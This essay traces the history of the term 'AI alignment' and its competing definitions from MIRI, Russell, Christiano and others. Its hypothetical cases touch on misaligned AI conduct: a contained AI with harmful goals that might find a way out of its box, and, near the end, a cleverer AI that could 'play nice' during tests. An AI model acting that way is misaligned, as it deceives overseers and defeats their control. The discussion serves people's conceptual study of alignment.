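MIRI's account of where it got the word "alignment" depends on memory. In 2020 Bensinger recalled that Russell had suggested it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly as a name for the field. After talking briefly with Yudkowsky, Bensinger added in a later comment that Russell and MIRI had both been looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem", now that the field was becoming established, and that both disliked "the control problem". By this account, Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use the term in public.

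Bensinger advised readers to treat this account with caution. He had shown the comment to Soares, who skimmed it and said it did not quite match his own recollections. The comment covered many years of MIRI's thinking, and Bensinger did not say which parts Soares remembered differently, so Soares did not necessarily deny that the conversation took place. Russell's use of "the problem of control" in his slides and in the subtitle of his 2019 book is a more specific reason to doubt that he disliked the word "control".

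In a LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the commenter davidad instead traced "AI alignment" to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in Russell's November essay. By his account, Bensinger picked it up from there and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. That date is plausible for Yudkowsky, who began his Arbital page that March and was not an author of the December agenda. But it is too late for MIRI as an institute, and the essay could have reached the agenda's drafters no more than two days before they are known to have switched terms. An earlier conversation with Russell fits the dates better, though the essay may still have introduced the phrase to people who had never spoken to him.

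In their online material for the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares instead credit the 2014 paper on corrigibility, which they write "also introduced the term 'AI alignment problem'" for what they had previously called the friendly AI problem. The evidence from the time is against this. MIRI announced the paper in October as Friendly AI research, and the agenda drafts still used the old name five days later. The workshop version of the paper uses "aligned" twice, once to say that a deceptive system's interests "aren't aligned with the programmers'" and once of a system "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations". But "alignment problem" does not appear in it. If the October text did introduce the phrase, Soares and his colleagues must have removed it just as MIRI was adopting it.

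According to another answer in the 2020 LessWrong discussion, the December agenda was the first MIRI paper to use the term. In his later comment, Bensinger likewise calls it MIRI's first public writing to reflect the switch. This dating fits the documents much better, although the agenda uses "aligned" and "superintelligence alignment", not the exact words "AI alignment".

Russell may not claim credit for the name. Another person who answered the question on LessWrong had just asked him at an event, and reported him as saying that he did not coin the name of the problem. The same answer traced the idea back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1960s. Dafoe and Russell had also credited Wiener, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with stating the problem clearly in 1960. But that credit is for the idea rather than the name,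 and the reported denial is second-hand and does not make clear which name Russell meant. He could truthfully say that he had not coined "AI alignment" even if he had suggested "value alignment" or "the alignment problem" to MIRI.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Russell only with "value alignment problem", the name for the main subproblem of matching an AI's preferences to human ones. He does not say there who shortened it. Another person in the 2020 discussion remembered Yudkowsky saying that the broader term derived from Russell's, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had derived it himself. The same person recalled him asking on Facebook for a good word for the field. A reader asked for a link to the post, but nobody supplied one.

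As davidad pointed out, Shapiro and Shachter had used the phrase "value alignment" before Russell, in a 2002 paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The paper had only 18 citations when davidad looked. He thought Russell could plausibly have taken the phrase from it, but had no evidence of this. Russell could also have arrived at the phrase independently, since "align" is a common verb and MIRI's papers had occasionally described AI as aligned with human values before the institute needed a new name.

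## After 2014: how "alignment" spread and what it came to mean

In 2015 "alignment" was still mostly MIRI's word. By the end of 2020 it was in the names of a research forum, a newsletter and a popular book. The people who adopted it used it for several different problems, and some of them now think the field needs another name.

### How the word spread

Yudkowsky used the term in the title of a talk at Stanford in May 2016, "The AI Alignment Problem: Why It's Hard, And Where To Start". He imagined Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia* as a robot whose utility function is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The function leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as whether the workshop floods and whether anyone gets killed. The robot also can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring in water to raise the probability slightly. Yudkowsky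 called the robot's utility function "misaligned" with ours, and called the search for a repair that won't break again later "AI alignment theory".

Paul Christiano, who had taken part in MIRI's November 2012 workshop, still preferred other words in 2016. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, Christiano (2016) treated the three terms as names for increasingly specific problems. "Control" meant getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and "value alignment" meant the more specific task of building AI that shares human preferences. He renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" in 2017, and later recalled that Bensinger and MIRI had suggested the word to him as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem".

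Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new research, in April 2018. On 10 July, Arnold (2018) introduced a trial version of a semi-private site for technical researchers in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. The full site opened on 29 October, when Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of its main aims was to help new people start doing technical alignment research. Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. davidad, who gave these last two dates on LessWrong, thought almost every current use of "AI alignment" came at least partly from MIRI, including its use at DeepMind and at OpenAI, which by then had an alignment team.

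Russell used other names for the whole problem. In *AI: The Story So Far*, his slides for a MIRI event, he proposed "provably beneficial" AI and kept "value alignment" as the heading for one part of it, learning what people value by watching them. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* has the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which is closer to Bostrom's term, which MIRI had rejected, than to "alignment", which MIRI credits to Russell.

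### Four definitions of "aligned"

MIRI's December 2014 definition applies only to systems smarter than humans. Such a system is aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The revised agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), keeps this wording but adds a footnote saying that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful, because Soares and Fallenstein did not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or sentient machines. They also rewrote the sentence in which "aligned" had referred only to a system's goals, which made the agenda more consistent than the original.

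MIRI announced a second agenda on 27 July 2016 and planned to spend about half of its research time on it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) asked how to ensure that the behaviour of learning systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators". The 2014 definition was about a system's goals and mentioned humanity in general, whereas this wording is about the system's behaviour and mentions the people running it. The introduction adds that such systems should act as their operators intend "without posing risks to society at large".

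Russell's value alignment requires a machine's objective to match the values of the human race. In the slides, Russell gave a robot only one objective, to realise human values as fully as possible. The robot starts out unsure what those values are and treats human behaviour as the best evidence about them. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off, since they will do so only if that better serves their values.

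On 7 April 2018, Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* offered the narrowest definition. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Teaching them more would make them a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

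In Christiano's example, A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H actually prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to buy what H wanted. Christiano accepted that a broader definition was defensible, but thought it would include problems that were much less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques. He also called his own definition "extremely imprecise", since nobody knew exactly what it means for an AI to "try" to do something or how to pin down what a person wants. This definition later became known as "intent alignment".

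### One example under each definition

Imagine a very capable AI that runs a drug laboratory, in three versions:

- **Obedient:** the operator wants to poison a city, and the AI willingly makes the poison.
- **Contained:** the AI would like to poison people, but its operators have restricted it so well that it can only make useful medicines, and it does.
- **Mistaken:** the operator wants patients to have the treatment they would choose, and the AI sincerely tries to provide it. But it wrongly concludes that they want to live as long as possible at any cost, and makes a drug that prolongs their lives in constant pain.

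The table gives the answer under each definition, beginning with Yudkowsky's of 2001, which concerned actions that benefit humans and do not harm them.

| Definition | Obedient | Contained | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, 2001 | No | Yes | No |
| MIRI, December 2014 | No | No | Unclear |
| MIRI, July 2016 | Unclear | Yes, while containment holds | No |
| Russell's value alignment | No | No | Unclear |
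| Christiano's intent alignment | Yes | No | Yes |

The obedient AI is aligned in Christiano's sense because it is trying to do what its operator wants, however terrible that is. It is not aligned under Russell's definition, which refers to everyone's values, or under MIRI's 2014 definition, because mass poisoning is not a beneficial goal. The 2016 wording is harder to apply because it refers to "interests", which may differ from what the operator wants. Poisoning people is against the operator's interests if it leads to prison, for example. It is also unclear whether the remark about risks to society is part of what "aligned" means or a separate requirement.

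The contained AI does only good, which is enough under the 2001 definition. Yudkowsky would have expected this to end badly, since he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. The 2016 definition is also about behaviour, but Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the AI failing to think of some strategy. They would therefore have objected to a container that works only because the AI has not yet found a way out. Christiano explicitly excluded this case, because for him alignment means avoiding a difference in preferences in the first place, and putting an AI "in a really secure box" is a different kind of solution.

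The mistaken AI is like Christiano's shopper, but with much more at stake, and he would call it aligned. It fails the two definitions based on behaviour, because it harms the patients and gives the operator something he did not want. Under Russell's definition and MIRI's 2014 definition, the answer depends on how one describes the AI's goal. If the goal is to give patients what they want, which is a good goal, the AI has made a factual error, but it is misaligned if its goal has become prolonging life whatever the consequences. Russell's robot should at least have asked the patients first, and an AI that often made such mistakes could hardly be called reliable.

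Christiano's answers are the opposite of the 2001 answers in all three cases. A researcher could therefore succeed completely at intent alignment and still build something that Yudkowsky would not originally have called Friendly.

### Whether MIRI and Russell differed from the start

Bensinger has argued that this confusion goes back to "Friendly AI" itself. In his comment recalling how Russell proposed the new word, he wrote that it "gradually came to light" that Russell and MIRI had understood the old term differently. By his account, Russell thought it meant giving an AI good goals that defer to humans, while MIRI thought it meant getting good results by whatever technical means worked, including limits on an AI's abilities and "boxing" (confinement). When both sides replaced "Friendly AI" with "alignment", each kept its own meaning.

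The contained AI is a good test of this claim because it has bad goals but behaves well. It is Friendly by the 2001 definition and misaligned by Russell's, as Bensinger's account would predict. The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook with Norvig gives some evidence of how he understood the older term. It explained friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans", which describes a machine's goals, whereas Yudkowsky's definition had described its behaviour.

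But MIRI's December 2014 definition leads to the same answers as Russell's in all three cases. That definition, which Bensinger quotes as the institute's first public use of the new word, is about goals. Yudkowsky's writing also gave readers good reason to think that Friendliness was about what an AI wants. His 2001 design was for an AI that would want to be Friendly, and in June 2014 he was still arguing for an AI with goals very close to those of the people it serves.

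The broad meaning is clearest in Yudkowsky's Arbital page of March 2015, which defines alignment in terms of good outcomes and even includes the debate about how fast an AI might become more capable. "Value alignment" is only one of seven design principles on the page; others include transparency and not pursuing a goal too hard.

Christiano doubted that many people had used the word so broadly. He pointed out, largely correctly, that the problems in the Stanford talk all concern an agent's goals. Yudkowsky's suspend button, for example, is supposed to work by changing the robot's utility function. Christiano at first thought the Arbital page came after most other uses of the term. When he learned how old it was, he accepted it as evidence that the word had a broad meaning early on, but he did not accept that this meaning had been clear to everyone.

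Bensinger's own boundary is not entirely clear either. In another comment he wrote that he wouldn't necessarily count research on how to "airgap" an AI, or cut it off from other computers, as alignment research, because this changes the AI's surroundings and not the AI. But he did count making a hostile AI too stupid to find a way to kill people, so that it has to cooperate. When someone objected that it would be odd to call an AI aligned while it "might desperately crave murdering all of us", Bensinger replied that this sounded like a lot of political alliances.

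He is therefore right that the 2001 definition differs from Russell's, but the documents do not show two settled meanings from the start. People at the institute had been using "Friendly AI" in both broad and narrow senses for years, as ChrisHallquist complained in 2012, and "alignment" came to have the same ambiguity.

### Why MIRI's aim narrowed

The institute's long-term ambition was still something like CEV. Bensinger explains that MIRI came to see this as unrealistic for a first powerful AI because of the rise of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. AI was improving too quickly for anyone to settle the details of CEV in time. Deep learning systems would also be much harder to understand and direct than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001.

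MIRI therefore turned to a smaller task. The first powerful AI would only have to perform what MIRI called a "pivotal act", one that would stop other AIs from destroying the world soon afterwards, and the rest could wait. Yudkowsky's test problem was to have an AI produce two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without doing anything strange or disruptive. This problem requires no theory of the good life, but Bensinger thought it involved all the main technical obstacles. He writes that, in practice, MIRI began to use "aligned" to mean something more like "aimable".

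The idea of aimability was already present in 2014. In the original agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called a design "alignable" if it would reliably pursue whatever goals it was given, and most of their research topics were about this. Soares had doubts about Bensinger's history as a whole, but his 2017 talk at Google supports this part of it.

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) spoke of aligning AI with "operators' goals". He thought people should not focus on the wrong group building advanced AI until they had reason to believe the right group could use it well. He said that if someone handed him a box that could find the input that maximises any mathematical function, he would know how to cause a catastrophe with it, but not how to do any good. He also recommended starting with limited goals instead of trying to "solve" all of morality, because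 precision makes accidents less likely.

Taylor and colleagues had described the same kind of limited goal in 2016. They wanted an AI that could look for a cure for Parkinson's disease by renting computers and searching through possible remedies, but would not fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. An operator can ask for this without first deciding what would be best for humanity.

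Working on the narrower aim first is reasonable if nobody can yet direct a powerful AI at all, but that aim doesn't address an AI that poisons someone because it was told to. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky did not want "alignment" to mean only doing what a particular person wants. He feared that idealistic young researchers would conclude from this definition that serious people make AI useful to the powerful, and that anyone hoping to benefit the world should go elsewhere.

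### Complaints about "alignment"

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Soares still preferred "alignment" to "safety", but wrote that the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need another. Yudkowsky went further and promoted the deliberately clumsy name "AI notkilleveryoneism", complaining that "AI safety" now referred to different topics that were easy to publish and fund. A critic of the movement observed that the new name had not caught on, so people worried about extinction had no name they all accepted.

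Christiano had some sympathy for "notkilleveryoneism" as a name for one particular concern. But when a LessWrong commenter wrote that the goal of alignment is to keep AI from killing everyone, Christiano replied that the word had never meant only that. Russell's value alignment, MIRI's "beneficial goals" and Christiano's own definition all require an AI to do more than leave people alive. The commenter conceded the point but maintained that discussions of alignment on LessWrong had usually been about extinction.

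Christiano had little patience with Yudkowsky's complaints that the word's meaning had drifted. He argued that if alignment covers whatever makes advanced AI produce good outcomes, it includes AI ethics and making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't start a war by accident. Bensinger answered that a precise term could distract researchers from the results they want. This is a good reason to have a word for the whole problem, but Christiano is right that such a broad definition makes it hard to tell anyone that their work is not alignment, because almost everyone in AI thinks their work leads to good outcomes.

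Another LessWrong writer proposed replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its makers or users intend, good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. When he polled people on Twitter, they split fairly evenly between these two meanings of "alignment". He compared using one word for both to putting engine designers and the makers of satellite navigation into a single field called "Gud Car Studies". He feared that, because choosing goals had no name of its own, researchers would concentrate on aimability, which was easier, and leave the goals to whoever succeeded first.

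Bensinger preferred to recognise three overlapping problems: intent alignment, the strawberry problem and CEV. Even three may be too few, since *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem", and progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on another. The six include preventing an AI takeover, making AI's reasoning intelligible and protecting people's ability to run their own lives.

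David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped set up the British government's AI safety institute, wrote two posts about these terms, both published by 9 April 2026. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he argues that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to seem more respectable, since the term also covered problems such as self-driving car crashes. This worked so well that some researchers who called their work "AI safety" were not working on extinction. "Alignment" then became the more specific term, but it has since become respectable too. One researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

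In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger traces this change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate the names of fruit if a user typed a few examples for it to continue, but it did not reliably follow instructions, because its makers had trained it only to predict text. Alignment techniques turned such models into a product that anyone could use. Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, whereas it had previously meant getting them to want to do it.

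"Intent alignment" was supposed to settle what "alignment" meant, but its own meaning has begun to change. Krueger himself explains it as an AI behaving as intended. In Christiano's sense, the mistaken AI in the drug laboratory is aligned because it has the right intentions, even though it does not behave as its operator intended.

The newer usage also covers fairly ordinary faults. Krueger recalls that racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment and safety work on language models. MIRI's 2014 definition would not apply to those models, because they were not smarter than humans. Christiano's definition would apply if it makes sense to say that such a model tries to do what its operator wants.

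The title of another LessWrong post, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, states the objection to this usage. Krueger also worries that success with today's models will make people too confident. He argues that when a company calls a model aligned, this means only that the model seems aligned to the company, because nobody can yet reliably check what goals a model has. A cleverer AI might "play nice" during tests. Companies also plan to have AI build its successors, which could work so differently that present techniques no longer apply.
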